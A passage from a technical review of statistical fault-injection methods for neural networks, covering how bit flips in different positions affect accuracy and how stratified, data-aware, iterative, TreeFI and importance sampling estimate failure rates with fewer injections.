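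*Not All Errors Are Equal* found the same dominance in FP16. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation while Phi was processing a BoolQ question reduced accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%. About 62% of BoolQ answers are "yes", so the model would have scored about the same by always answering "yes". For the other positions, accuracy ranged from 80.46% to a reported 92.89%. The upper figure is well above the fault-free accuracy and may be a misprint for 82.89%.

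### When mantissa and sign flips matter

A mantissa flip changes a number by at most half its size, and a sign flip changes it by exactly twice its size. One such change rarely alters an image classifier's winning class, because the changed value is one of hundreds of terms in a sum and the winning class usually leads by a comfortable margin. In Ruospo and colleagues' ResNet-20 results, only faults in the lowest 20 mantissa bits caused no failures, so their claim that mantissa and sign faults in FP32 weights do not cause wrong predictions is too strong.

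Generated text is much more sensitive if any change counts as a failure. In the experiment by Yamamoto and Matsuura, flipping even the lowest mantissa bit changed at least one response in 64% of injections, and on average it changed about 20% of the responses that used the corrupted value. The model picks one token at a time, so a tiny error can change a close choice between two tokens, and every later token depends on that choice. In one case, a mantissa flip changed a suggested name for an atom from "Helium" to "Oxygen" and left most of the answer intact. The flips caused these differences, because the model always picked its most likely token and 60 trials without a fault reproduced the original text exactly.

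Across all 16 bit positions, 86% of the 2,400 injections changed at least one response, but only 7.3% (plus or minus about one percentage point) caused collapse. Someone who needs exactly reproducible text would use the first figure as the failure rate, while an operator who only needs coherent answers would use the second. Neither figure measures whether coherent answers contain new factual errors.

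Image generators are also sensitive to mantissa errors. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, tested 16 models in three formats by flipping the same bit position in every number of a chosen tensor. They counted how many of the lowest bits they could flip, one position at a time, before quality fell too far. The limit was a 1% rise in perplexity for language models, a drop of one percentage point in accuracy for classifiers, and a sudden loss of image fidelity for image generators.

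| Model | FP16 (10 mantissa bits) | BF16 (7) | FP32 (23) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, image generator | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| PixArt-α, image generator | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Llama-3 8B, language model | 9 | 7 | 23 |
| ViT-L/16, image classifier | 11 | 8 | 24 |

ViT-L/16 tolerated flips in every mantissa position and in the lowest exponent bit. The image generators lost quality from flips in mantissa bits well below the exponent, since an image can be visibly wrong without changing category. These tests corrupted every number in a tensor, which is far harsher than corrupting one, so the results are not failure rates for single soft errors. A position that passes should be safe for a single flip under the same quality limit, but one that fails may still be harmless when only one number is wrong.

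Sign errors become serious when many of them shift values in the same direction. Mubarik and colleagues also held sign bits at a fixed value in attention scores, which determine how strongly a model links each word to the others. Holding them at 0, which makes the affected scores positive, raised perplexity by a factor of more than 1,500 in the worst case. Holding them at 1 raised it by less than 10%, because most of the scores were already negative or close to zero.

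## Sampling each layer and bit position separately

Nearly all failures in an FP32 network come from just one of the 32 bit positions, so about 97% of the injections in a random sample of the whole network hit bits that rarely cause failures. Stratified sampling divides the fault list into strata, such as one bit position in one layer, and draws a separate random sample from each. This can estimate the overall failure rate more precisely with the same number of injections. With many more injections, it also gives a usable failure rate for every layer and bit position.

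### Combining the strata

Suppose that stratum h contains N_h of the N faults, a share of W_h = N_h/N. The experimenter injects n_h of them and measures a failure rate of p̂_h. The estimate for the whole network is the average of these rates, weighted by share:

p̂ = Σ W_h × p̂_h

The samples are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h × (N_h − n_h)/(N_h − 1)

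The last factor is the finite population correction, applied within each stratum. The margin of error is t times the square root of this variance, as before.

A simple identity shows why dividing the list helps:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h × p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h × (p_h − p)²

The left side is the variance of a single draw from the whole list. On the right, the terms in p_h(1 − p_h) measure the variation inside the strata, and the squared terms measure the differences between them. In a simple random sample, both kinds of variation add to the error. Under proportional allocation, each stratum gets its share W_h of the tests, so no sample can contain too many or too few flips of bit 30, and the differences between strata stop contributing. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) cites the textbook result that proportional allocation always has a smaller variance than simple random sampling,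 if one ignores the finite population correction. (If all the strata fail at the same rate, the two are equal.)

Proportional allocation still spends many tests where there is little to learn. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, build up a better allocation one test at a time. Adding a test to a stratum that already has n_h reduces the variance by

W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h(n_h + 1)),

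give or take the small correction for finite strata. If the experimenter always gives the next test to the stratum with the largest reduction, the result is the best possible allocation at every budget. As the budget grows, the number of tests in each stratum becomes proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work. It favours large strata and those with failure rates near 50%, where the outcome of a test is hardest to predict. If tests take longer in some strata, the allocation also divides by the square root of the cost per test.

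The vision-transformer campaign by Bhaduri and colleagues gives realistic numbers. On ViT-Tiny, 87.35% of tested flips in bit 30 caused failures, as did 0.56% of those in the other seven exponent bits and none of those in the mantissa and sign bits. If these were the true rates and each bit position were a stratum, the three allocations would compare as follows:

| Allocation | Variance of the estimate, times n | Tests needed to match 16,538 random ones |
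| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | 0.0277 | 16,538 |
| Proportional | 0.0047 | about 2,800 |
| Neyman | 0.0007 | about 430 |

The result in the last row is too optimistic because Neyman allocation treats the measured failure rate of zero for the 24 mantissa and sign bits as exact. It would put 39% of the tests on bit 30, 61% on the other exponent bits and none on those 24 bits, which make up three-quarters of all flips. The best allocation generally depends on the failure rates that the campaign is supposed to measure, so any experimenter who uses it has to guess them.

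### Four designs on two networks

In their 2023 study, Ruospo and colleagues compared four ways of sampling stuck-at faults in the weights of ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2. Both networks classify the small colour photos of CIFAR-10 into ten categories, with test accuracies of 91.7% and 92.01% respectively. The exhaustive campaigns on both networks provided the true failure rates.

All four designs aimed at a margin of one percentage point with 99% confidence, but they applied it to different populations:

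- The network-wide design applies the sample-size formula once, to the whole fault list.
- The layer design applies it to each layer.
- The layer-and-bit design applies it to each bit position in each layer, with p = 0.5 throughout. ResNet-20 has 20 layers and 32 bit positions, which makes 640 strata.
- The data-aware design uses the same 640 strata but replaces 0.5 with a guess based on the weights.

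These are the resulting sample sizes for ResNet-20:

| Design | First layer | Each of the five largest layers | Whole network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network-wide | 27 | 2,284 | 16,625 |
| By layer | 10,389 | 16,524 | 307,650 |
| By layer and bit | 26,272 | 434,464 | 4,885,760 |
| Data-aware | 2,732 | 16,563 | 207,837 |
| Exhaustive | 27,648 | 2,359,296 | 17,174,144 |

The network-wide sample estimates the overall rate well but can't be used to rank the layers. If the first layer fails at the network's average rate of 1.16%, its 27 sampled faults will include no failures in 73% of campaigns, giving an estimated rate of zero. In the other campaigns, the estimate will be at least 3.7%, or one failure in 27. If the layer were twice as fragile as the average, it would still show no failures in 53% of campaigns and look like one of the safest. These errors barely affect the overall estimate,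 since the first layer holds only 0.16% of the faults.

Sampling each layer separately fixes this but requires injecting 18.5 times as many faults. For large populations, the required sample size barely depends on population size, so each new population needs its own sample of up to 16,641 faults. Sampling each bit position within a layer separately multiplies the number of populations by 32. The number of faults to inject rises only 16-fold, because many of these populations are so small that the finite population correction reduces the sample. In the first layer, each bit position has only 864 stuck-at faults, and the sample includes 821 of them. At the speed of the exhaustive campaign, sampling by layer would take about 16 hours, and sampling by layer and bit position would take about ten and a half days.

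A large network has no such small strata to keep the total down. With 100 large layers of 32-bit weights, the layer-and-bit design would need 3,200 samples of about 16,641 faults each, or 53 million injections. The total grows with each added layer, but no longer with the number of weights per layer.

Many questions need less detail. An engineer who only wants to know which bit positions are dangerous across the network has 32 populations to sample, one for each bit position. In their 2025 paper, Ruospo and colleagues report that this design needs 516,496 injections for ResNet-20, about a tenth of the layer-and-bit total. For MobileNetV2 it needs 530,509, compared with 14,894,400 for the layer-and-bit design.

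### The measured errors

Ruospo and colleagues recalculated the margin of error after each campaign, using the measured failure rates, and averaged it over the layers:

| Design | ResNet-20: share of faults tested (%) | ResNet-20: average margin (points) | MobileNetV2: injections | MobileNetV2: share of faults tested (%) | MobileNetV2: average margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
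| Network-wide | 0.09 | 1.57 | 16,639 | 0.01 | 3.28 |
| By layer | 1.79 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| By layer and bit | 28.45 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 10.56 | 0.001 |
| Data-aware | 1.21 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.55 | 0.008 |

They also drew ten samples of each design from the first layer of ResNet-20 and compared them with the exhaustive result. The network-wide samples had an unacceptably wide margin. The margins of the other designs stayed below one point, although the data-aware margin was slightly wider than the layer-and-bit margin.

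The ResNet-20 column is consistent with the sample size. A sample sized for a one-point margin at an assumed failure rate of 0.5 has a margin of 2√(p(1 − p)) points when the true rate is p. At 1.16%, that is 0.21 points, close to the published 0.19 for the layer design. With this margin, two layers must differ by about 0.3 points to be ranked reliably.

The MobileNetV2 column probably contains a calculation error. The network's overall failure rate is 1.11%, so the layer design should again have a margin of about 0.21 points, yet the published figure is 0.01. A margin that small would require typical layers to fail at about 0.0025%, but the two layers whose exhaustive rates appear in the 2025 paper fail at 1.27% and 1.36%, and one of them holds almost a fifth of all the faults. The published margins for the two bit-level designs are also too small, since they should be at least about 0.03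 points if the layers resemble the network average. The ResNet-20 results are therefore the better guide to how the designs compare.

In those results, the data-aware design uses a third fewer injections than the layer design, yet its average margin is less than half as large because it distributes tests differently across bits. In one of the largest layers, a random sample of 16,524 faults includes about 516 in bit 30. The data-aware sample is almost the same size but includes 13,577 faults, or 82%, in that bit, where nearly all the uncertainty is.

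Dividing the list also makes the overall rate much more precise than one point, because independent errors in the strata partly cancel. For ResNet-20, in the worst case of p = 0.5, a one-point margin in every layer gives an overall margin of 0.33 points, and a one-point margin for every bit position in every layer gives 0.06 points. Both designs therefore use many more injections than are needed for an overall margin of one point.

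Ruospo and colleagues divided the list because they believed the formula requires all faults to be equally dangerous. It doesn't, but the division is still worthwhile because it guarantees enough tests in each part.

### Guessing the failure rate from the weights

The data-aware method assumes that a bit flip is more likely to cause a failure if it changes the weight by a larger amount. It needs no injections to set the sample size, only the trained weights. For each bit position i, it works as follows:

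1. Count the share of weights in which the bit is 0, f₀(i), and the share in which it is 1, f₁(i).
2. Calculate the average distance between the original and the corrupted weight for flips from 0 to 1, D₀₁(i), and for flips from 1 to 0, D₁₀(i).
3. Combine them into the average change over all the weights: D(i) = D₀₁(i) × f₀(i) + D₁₀(i) × f₁(i).
4. Rescale the averages so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 0.5: p(i) = 0.5 × (D(i) − D_min)/(D_max − D_min).
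5. Put p(i) into the sample-size formula for that bit position in every layer.

The fourth step leaves outliers out of the rescaling and assigns them an assumed rate of 0.5. Otherwise, bit 30 would set the top of the scale, and every other position would get an assumed rate of almost zero.

The published sample for one of ResNet-20's largest layers has 16,563 tests. Bit 30, with an assumed rate of 0.5, accounts for 13,577 of them. That leaves 2,986 for the other 31 positions, or about 96 each, which corresponds to an average assumed rate of roughly 0.15%. Read literally, the formula would also give 0.5 to the largest of these remaining positions, but two positions at that rate would need 27,154 tests, more than the whole sample.

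The saving seems to depend on such details. When Bires and colleagues applied the data-aware method to the weights of ResNet8, a smaller network, it required 753,050 injections at the same margin and confidence, more than three times the ResNet-20 total. Treating outliers differently could produce a gap of that size.

The rescaled number depends only on how far a flip moves a weight, so it is not really a probability of failure. A given bit position gets the same assumed rate in the first layer and the last, however differently the two layers respond. Doubling the average change doubles the assumed rate (if D_min is negligible), but there is no reason to expect twice as many failures. The number does work as a rough ordering of FP32 bit positions, because one position has a far higher value than the rest.

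The method also uses more tests than necessary if an engineer only wants the overall rate. Each stratum gets enough tests for the same one-point margin, which is reasonable for comparing layers, but it means that in large strata the number of tests is proportional to p(1 − p) and doesn't depend on the stratum's size. The first layer of ResNet-20 therefore gets 1.3% of the data-aware tests while holding 0.16% of the faults. Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise overall rate for a fixed number of tests, makes the number of tests in each stratum proportional to its size times the square root of p(1 − p).

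Data-aware sampling helps less as the error margin tightens. For a margin of 0.1 point in each stratum, the data-aware sample for ResNet-20 grows to 1,933,997 faults, according to the 2025 paper by Ruospo and colleagues. Using p = 0.5 would still take more than eight times as many, about 16.6 million. At 0.01 point, the data-aware sample is 11,497,921 faults, two-thirds of the population. An exhaustive campaign then takes only about 50% longer and has no sampling error.

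### When the assumed rate is too low

Setting p to 0.5 can only make a sample larger than necessary. Any other value is a bet. If the assumed rate is a and the true rate is p, the margin becomes

e × √( p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)) )

instead of e. With an assumed rate of 0.15%, the formula asks for 100 tests to get a one-point margin at 99% confidence. These are the consequences if the true rate is higher:

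| True failure rate (%) | Actual margin (points) | Chance that all 100 tests are harmless (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 1.0 | 86 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 37 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

The estimate stays unbiased because the tests are still a random sample of the stratum, but its margin of error is wider than planned. At a true rate of 5%, the experimenter will almost certainly see failures and can add more tests. At 1%, more than a third of campaigns produce none, and the usual formula then gives a margin of zero, so the experimenter doesn't notice the mistake.

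A wrong guess harms the estimate for one stratum much more than the estimate of the overall rate. Suppose a bit position gets 100 tests in each of ResNet-20's layers and has a true failure rate of 2%. The estimated rate for that bit in each layer is uncertain by 3.6 percentage points. Averaged over the layers, the position's rate is uncertain by about 1.2 points. Since the position holds one thirty-second of the faults, it adds less than 0.04 points to the uncertainty of the network's rate.

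An assumed rate that is too high is safer as long as it doesn't exceed 0.5, because above that the required sample shrinks again. Bhaduri and colleagues assumed a rate of 86% for bit 30 and planned 514 tests for a three-point margin at 95% confidence, about half of the 1,067 that p = 0.5 would have required. The measured rate was 87%, close to their assumption. If the true rate had been 50%, the margin would have been 4.3 points.

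If the assumed failure rate for a stratum is exactly zero, the sample-size formula gives it no tests. The rescaling in the data-aware method always assigns zero to at least one bit position, the one with the smallest average change. The estimate for that position is then an untested assumption, and its error could be as large as the stratum's entire share of flips. A single FP32 bit position holds 3.1% of all flips, which is more than the 2.3% of flips that cause failures in the whole of ResNet-20.

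The assumption held for these two image classifiers, since Ruospo and colleagues found no failures in the lowest 20 bits of either. But that result depends on what counts as a failure. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's language-model experiment, flipping even the lowest mantissa bit often changed a response, and a rule that skips the position with the smallest numerical change would have skipped that bit.

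Estimating the rates from a small trial run has the same problem. A stratum with no failures in the trial has a measured variance of zero, so Neyman allocation gives it no further tests. Morikawa and colleagues tried such rules for estimating a model's average error on a collection of online comments. When the trial samples were small, the rules could perform more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation. Their proposed method starts every stratum with at least two tests, the minimum for calculating a variance. That is far too few for rare failures. It is better to base the minimum on the upper bound one would accept if no test produced a failure. About 300 tests without a failure limit a stratum's failure rate to 1% at 95% confidence.

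### How untested bits dominate the bound

The bit-position campaign on ViT-Tiny shows what this means for a real result. Bhaduri and colleagues ran 2,055 tests, and multiplying each group's failure rate by its share of the 32 bit positions gives its contribution to the overall rate. This treats the tests as uniform draws from the weights:

| Bits | Share of all flips | Failures in tests | Contribution (points) | Uncertainty at 95% (points) |
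| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1/32 | 449 in 514 | 2.73 | ±0.09 |
| 23 to 29 | 7/32 | 8 in 1,421 | 0.12 | ±0.09 |
| 0 to 22 (mantissa) | 23/32 | 0 in 115 | 0 | up to 1.85 |
| 31 (sign) | 1/32 | 0 in 5 | 0 | up to 1.41 |

The failure rate for bit 30 is uncertain by 2.87 percentage points, but this adds only 0.09 points to the uncertainty of the overall rate because bit 30 receives 1/32 of all flips. Weighting reduces the mantissa's uncertainty much less because the mantissa receives 72% of flips. Its failure rate could still be as high as 2.57% after 115 tests without a failure.

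These counts give an overall rate of 2.85%, with a margin of plus or minus 0.12 points from the variance formula. That margin is misleading because it reflects only the eight exponent bits. The other 24 positions have zero measured variance, so they add nothing to it. Even if the exponent bits' true rates equal their estimates, the tests are compatible with a true overall rate of up to about 4.7%.

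Adding the limits for the mantissa and the sign bit would be too pessimistic, because both rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. Combining such limits exactly is usually awkward, but here it is easy because each of the 24 positions had five tests. The 120 harmless tests limit the average failure rate across these positions to 2.47%. The positions make up three-quarters of the bits, so they contribute 1.85 percentage points to the bound, the same as the mantissa alone.

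The allocation of tests was a bigger problem than their number. If Bhaduri and colleagues had moved 1,000 of the 1,421 exponent tests to the mantissa and sign bits and again seen no failures, the limit for those bits would have fallen from 1.85 to 0.20 points, while the uncertainty from bits 23 to 29 would have risen only from 0.09 to about 0.16 points. They would have needed about 2,400 mantissa tests to lower the mantissa's limit to the 0.09 points of bit 30. Their later campaign on ViT-Small ran 4,600 mantissa tests and 200 sign-bit tests, all harmless, which limits the combined contribution of those 24 bit positions to 0.05 points.

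For ViT-Tiny, the network-wide campaign can tighten the limit on failures from mantissa and sign bits. Its 16,538 random injections gave an overall failure rate of 2.93%. If both campaigns drew the weights in the same way, subtracting the 2.85 points from the exponent bits leaves 0.08 points for the mantissa and sign together, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.32 points. The limit from the dedicated tests is much looser, at 1.85 points, because about 12,400 of the network-wide injections must have hit mantissa or sign bits. Sorting those injections by bit position would have tightened the limit further without new tests. If none of them had caused a failure, the limit would have been 0.02 points.

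## Adjusting the sample to early results and stored values

The designs described so far fix the number of tests before the first injection, using either the worst case of p = 0.5 or a guess based on the weights. A campaign's early results soon give a better guess. In their 2025 paper, Ruospo and colleagues estimate p from a small initial sample, then use the estimate to decide how many more faults to inject. Other researchers choose faults according to the stored value that a flip would corrupt, or search directly for the dangerous bits.

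### Letting the first results set the next sample

The iterative method needs a target margin and a much wider starting margin. It works as follows:

1. Put p = 0.5 and the starting margin into the sample-size formula, and inject that many random faults.
2. Calculate the failure rate P and its margin E from the results.
3. Stop if E is no larger than the target.
4. Otherwise, choose a new margin and put it into the formula together with the measured P. The formula gives the new total.
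5. Inject the extra faults, pool all the results and return to step 2.

The new margin comes from a parabola:

e_next = e_target + 4 × (E/3 − e_target) × P(1 − P)

The next margin is a third of the current one if P is 0.5, and close to the target if P is close to 0 or 1. If a third of the current margin is already below the target, the method uses the target. A rate near 0 or 1 needs relatively few tests, so going almost straight to the target wastes few of them. A rate near 50% needs many tests, and an intermediate step gives the experimenter a better estimate before the largest batch.

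In one run on ResNet-20, the target margin of error was one percentage point at 99% confidence, and the starting margin was five points. The first 670 tests gave a failure rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. A third of 1.14 is below the target, so the next step used the one-point target itself, which required 206 more tests. The run stopped after 876 tests with a margin of 0.98 points and an estimated failure rate of 1.28%, compared with a true rate of 1.16%.

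Those percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of faults, since 1.32% of 670 is 8.8. Ruospo and colleagues presumably averaged the share of wrong predictions over all faults and images instead of classifying each fault as a failure or not. Because shares between 0 and 1 vary no more than yes-or-no results with the same average, this would make their margins slightly too wide, which is harmless.

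The table gives average totals over ten runs at 99% confidence. The earlier iterative method halves the margin in every round.

| Network | Target margin (points) | Fixed sample, p = 0.5 | Earlier iterative method | 2025 method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 1 | 16,625 | not compared | 980 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.1 | 1,517,100 | 80,734 | 69,959 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 15,567,517 | 5,359,619 | 5,255,416 |
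| MobileNetV2 | 1 | 16,639 | not compared | 908 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.1 | 1,644,693 | 80,582 | 70,714 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.01 | 76,336,021 | 7,020,572 | 6,931,371 |

At the speed of the exhaustive ResNet-20 campaign, reaching a margin of 0.1 point takes less than four hours with the 2025 method and more than three days with the fixed sample. Reaching 0.01 point takes about 11 days with the 2025 method and about 34 days with the fixed sample.

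Some of this saving comes from accepting lower precision. The fixed sample of 16,625 gives ResNet-20 an actual margin of 0.21 points instead of the one point requested. The iterative run gave 1.28% plus or minus 0.98 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. A margin of 0.21 points requires about 16,000 tests with either method. The iterative method is useful because it stops at roughly the requested margin and doesn't require a guess for p.

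### The gain over halving the margin

The halving method comes from work on the LEON3, a 32-bit processor, where it cut the experiments from 23 days to 27 hours. *Robustness assessment through iterative statistical fault injection* (2018), a dataset from the Universitat Politècnica de València, contains exhaustive LEON3 results and scripts that simulate three kinds of campaign. One uses the conservative fixed sample, another stops at a target margin, and the third stops at a time limit. Stopping at a time limit is statistically safer than stopping at a target margin. As long as failing tests take about as long as harmless ones, the time limit does not bias the estimate downward, so an ordinary confidence interval remains valid.

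On ResNet-20, the parabola needs 13% fewer tests than halving at a target of 0.1 point and 2% fewer at 0.01 point. In one of the ten runs at 0.1 point, for example, halving took four rounds and 84,731 tests and ended with a margin of 0.094 points, below the target. The parabola took two rounds and 72,506 tests and ended at almost exactly 0.1. Halving's tighter margin and slightly higher estimated rate account for the whole difference. The parabola reduces the number of rounds more substantially, from seven to three at the finest target. Each round requires stopping the campaign, analysing the results and starting again.

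The same run shows how the stopping rule favours low estimates. After the first round, the estimate was 1.24%, and the parabola set the next margin at about 0.106 points, slightly above the target of 0.1. The run stopped after the second round because the new estimate was low, at 1.10%. If the estimate had been 1.24% again, or the true rate of 1.16%, the margin would have stayed above 0.1 and the run would have continued. At the true rate, a 0.1-point margin requires about 76,000 tests, and the ten runs averaged 8% fewer. The effect on the margin is tiny here but becomes serious when failures are rare.

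### When the first sample finds no failures

If the first batch of tests produces no failures, the calculated margin of error is zero and the campaign stops, whatever the target margin. Ruospo and colleagues start with about 1,849 tests when the target is 0.1 or 0.01 percentage points. If each fault either causes a failure or doesn't, and the true failure rate is 0.05%, 40% of campaigns find no failures in that batch and stop. Those campaigns estimate a rate of zero, which is off by five times the target margin when the target is 0.01 percentage points.

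This problem doesn't affect the published network-wide results, because both networks have failure rates above 1%, which makes a first sample without failures practically impossible. It is more likely to affect results for single layers and bit positions. When Ruospo and colleagues applied the method to each of ResNet-20's 32 bit positions, every position except bit 30 reached the target after the first batch. The campaign took 35,198 tests, compared with 516,496 at p = 0.5, and about 14,500 of them went to bit 30.

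The early stops in that campaign were justified because the target was one percentage point, and 670 harmless tests put an upper bound of 0.69% on the failure rate at 99% confidence. For a target of 0.1 point, even 1,849 harmless tests are too few, because they only lower the bound to 0.25%.

The remedy takes few extra tests. If the first batch contains at least 4.6 divided by the target margin (as a fraction) and produces no failures, stopping is justified. This requires about 4,600 tests for a margin of 0.1 percentage point and 46,000 for 0.01 point, which is less than 1% of the tests the method used on ResNet-20 at the 0.01-point target. A confidence sequence would also account for the milder bias from stopping on a low but nonzero estimate.

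### Savings layer by layer

To estimate a separate rate for each layer at a one-point margin, the iterative method needed an average of 15,416 tests on ResNet-20, 95% fewer than the 307,650 required at p = 0.5. On MobileNetV2 it needed 41,891 tests, also 95% fewer than the fixed sample of 838,988 for the same estimates. Ruospo and colleagues report a saving of 99.71% for MobileNetV2 because they compare against the 14,894,400 tests of the layer-and-bit design, although the iterative campaign estimated only one rate per layer.

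The iterative method saves less in small layers and at fine margins. At a target margin of 0.01 point, the fixed and iterative designs both test more than 99% of the faults in ResNet-20's first layer. In the network's largest layers, the iterative method tests 75% to 79% of the faults, compared with 98.6% for the fixed design. In two MobileNetV2 layers with similar failure rates, iterating saves nothing in the layer with 55,296 faults but reduces the share tested from 86% to 24% in the layer with 26 million.

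The data-aware method, which guesses p from the weights, needs fewer tests than the iterative method in one case. For a margin of 0.01 point in every layer of ResNet-20, it needs 11,497,921 tests, while the iterative method needs 13,963,231. This is probably because the iterative method draws from each layer as a whole, so most of its tests hit mantissa bits, which the data-aware method mostly skips. The data-aware method's smaller total therefore depends on its assumption that those bits rarely matter, which the iterative method does not make. On MobileNetV2, which has larger layers, the iterative method needs 6% fewer tests than the data-aware method even at this margin.

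### Grouping faults by stored value

In TreeFI, Bires and colleagues take advantage of the fact that flipping the same bit can enlarge one value and shrink another. For each bit position in each layer, they divide the values into ranges and sample each range separately:

1. Run the network without faults and build a histogram of the values in each layer, with bins 0.0001 wide. For weights, read the values directly from the model.
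2. For each bit position, calculate how far a flip would move the values in each bin. A regression tree then cuts the range of values at the points where that distance changes sharply. In practice it produces at most about 15 intervals.
3. Give each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change.
4. Distribute the tests in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of values in the interval. This is Neyman allocation with the risk score in place of the unknown failure rate.
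5. Inject the faults, measure the failure rate in each interval, and average the rates with the weights W.

The histogram saves time, since sorting the raw activations of a large network can take more than a day, while counting them in bins takes seconds. The injections still use the exact values.

The risk score is

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (d − log₁₀(γ × a_max)))),

where d is the average base-10 logarithm of the change in the interval and a_max is the largest fault-free value in the layer. The bias factor γ sets how large a change must be, relative to a_max, to get a score of 0.5. The sharpness s sets how quickly the score rises from 0 to 1 around that point. Bires and colleagues use s = 2 throughout.

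In a layer whose largest activation is 10, with γ = 10, a change of 100 scores 0.5. Flipping bit 30 of an activation of 5 changes it by 5, which scores 0.07, while flipping bit 27 changes it by more than 300,000, which scores 0.999. The allocation formula favours intervals with scores near 0.5 over intervals with scores this low or this high.

### TreeFI's results

For ResNet8, Bires and colleagues could compare the methods with an exhaustive campaign on activations. All the sampling methods aimed for a one-point margin at 99% confidence:

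| ResNet8 activations | Tests | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TreeFI, γ = 10 | 34,934 | 28 minutes |
| Data-aware method | 740,354 | 7 hours 13 minutes |
| Iterative method | 979,021 | 9 hours 35 minutes |
| Exhaustive | 9,437,184 | not given |

TreeFI and the exhaustive campaign identified the same bits and layers as most vulnerable, and TreeFI had a lower average error in the most fragile layers than the other two methods. Bires and colleagues repeated the campaign 15 times with different random seeds to check that the estimates were stable.

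Ruospo and colleagues found that the iterative method needed far fewer injections than the data-aware method at this margin, but they ran it once per layer. The comparison with TreeFI, where the iterative method ranks last among the sampling methods, needs a result for every bit position in every layer. Each of those small populations then gets its own first batch at p = 0.5, including the many whose faults turn out to be harmless.

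The savings are larger on the DeiT transformers, whose activations allow far more possible faults. TreeFI needed 24,254 to 34,816 tests across the three sizes of DeiT, 48 to 72 times fewer than the 1.66 to 1.78 million needed by the data-aware method. It covered all of DeiT-Tiny in 6 hours 42 minutes, while the data-aware method took 111.5 hours for the first three layers alone. Exhaustive testing was infeasible on these networks, so the evidence for TreeFI's accuracy is its broad agreement with the data-aware method on the layers where both ran.

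Weights vary less than activations, so TreeFI has less variation to exploit. With γ = 20, it needed 79,426 tests for all the weights in ResNet8, compared with 753,050 for the data-aware method and 1,043,629 for the iterative one. On six layers of DeiT-Tiny, it needed 48,465, compared with 310,446 and 694,557 respectively. Across the three networks tested, its estimates differed from those of the other methods by less than 0.05 points on average.

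### How much the margin owes to the risk scores

The weighted average in the last step is unbiased whatever the risk scores, provided that every interval gets some tests and every fault within an interval has the same chance of selection. The margin does depend on the scores, because TreeFI sets the number of tests by treating the scores as failure rates, even though it calculates them before any injection, from the size of the numerical change alone.

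Raising γ from 1 to 10 lowers the scores of the milder flips, which reduces the required number of tests by a factor of 2.9 on ResNet8 and 4.7 on DeiT-Small, even though the network, the faults and the target margin stay the same. If the larger sample was necessary to guarantee a margin of one point, the smaller one cannot guarantee it.

TreeFI used 1,042 tests on the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, or about 33 per bit position if they were spread evenly over 32 positions. If all 33 tests at a position are harmless, its failure rate could still be as high as 8.7% at 95% confidence. A margin of one percentage point for each bit position in this layer therefore has to depend mostly on the assumption that small changes are harmless.

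The formula also assigns almost no tests to intervals with scores near 1. Flipping bit 30 in an activation of 0.05 changes it by about 10³⁷, which puts the score so close to 1 that the interval gets practically no tests. Almost all the tests for bit 30 then go to values above 2, which the flip only shrinks. This would be safe only if the enlarged values always caused a failure, but flips of the top exponent bit in weights or cached values do not always cause one. Bires and colleagues specify no minimum number of tests per interval, though their software must presumably run a few in each to measure a rate.

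Their own experiment confirms that the margin holds only for some settings. They tried 88 combinations of sharpness and bias on ResNet8 activations and compared each with the exhaustive results. The error stayed within one point for every bit position in every layer in only 60 combinations, although all 88 had the same nominal margin. Every combination with a sharpness of 3 or less passed, even with γ as high as 50,000, while only three bias values passed at a sharpness of 16 or more. At high sharpness, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, so some intervals get too few tests. The default of s = 2 is therefore reasonable for ResNet8, but nobody can repeat this check on a network too large for exhaustive testing.

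TreeFI may also sample activations unevenly within an interval. It goes through the images and picks one eligible value at random from each, so an activation in an image with two eligible values is 100 times as likely to be picked as one in an image with 200. Weighting each result by the number of eligible values in its image would correct this. The close match with the exhaustive results suggests that the bias is small in ResNet8.

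The experimenter can still get a valid bound from the same tests by ignoring the risk scores after the campaign, calculating the margin from the measured failure rates, and using exact limits for intervals without failures. If the result is too wide, the experimenter can run a second batch of tests where the uncertainty is greatest.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives every fault its own chance of selection and reweights the results to correct for the uneven draw. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, in *Thales*, use it to estimate a network's average accuracy after one fault in an accelerator's flip-flops. Their estimate from n tests is

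(1/n) × Σ πᵢ × Aᵢ / qᵢ,

where πᵢ is the probability that a hardware fault lands on variable i, Aᵢ is the accuracy with that fault, and qᵢ is the probability of drawing it for the test.

The πᵢ vary widely because a value that stays longer in the hardware is more exposed. In the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer is about 60 times as likely to be hit as one in the twelfth. If the experimenter draws all variables with equal probability, the results for a few exposed ones are multiplied by very large factors in the average. On the three larger networks, uniform sampling gave accuracy estimates above 100% even after thousands of tests. Setting qᵢ equal to πᵢ turns the estimate into a plain average of measured accuracies, which cannot exceed 100%.

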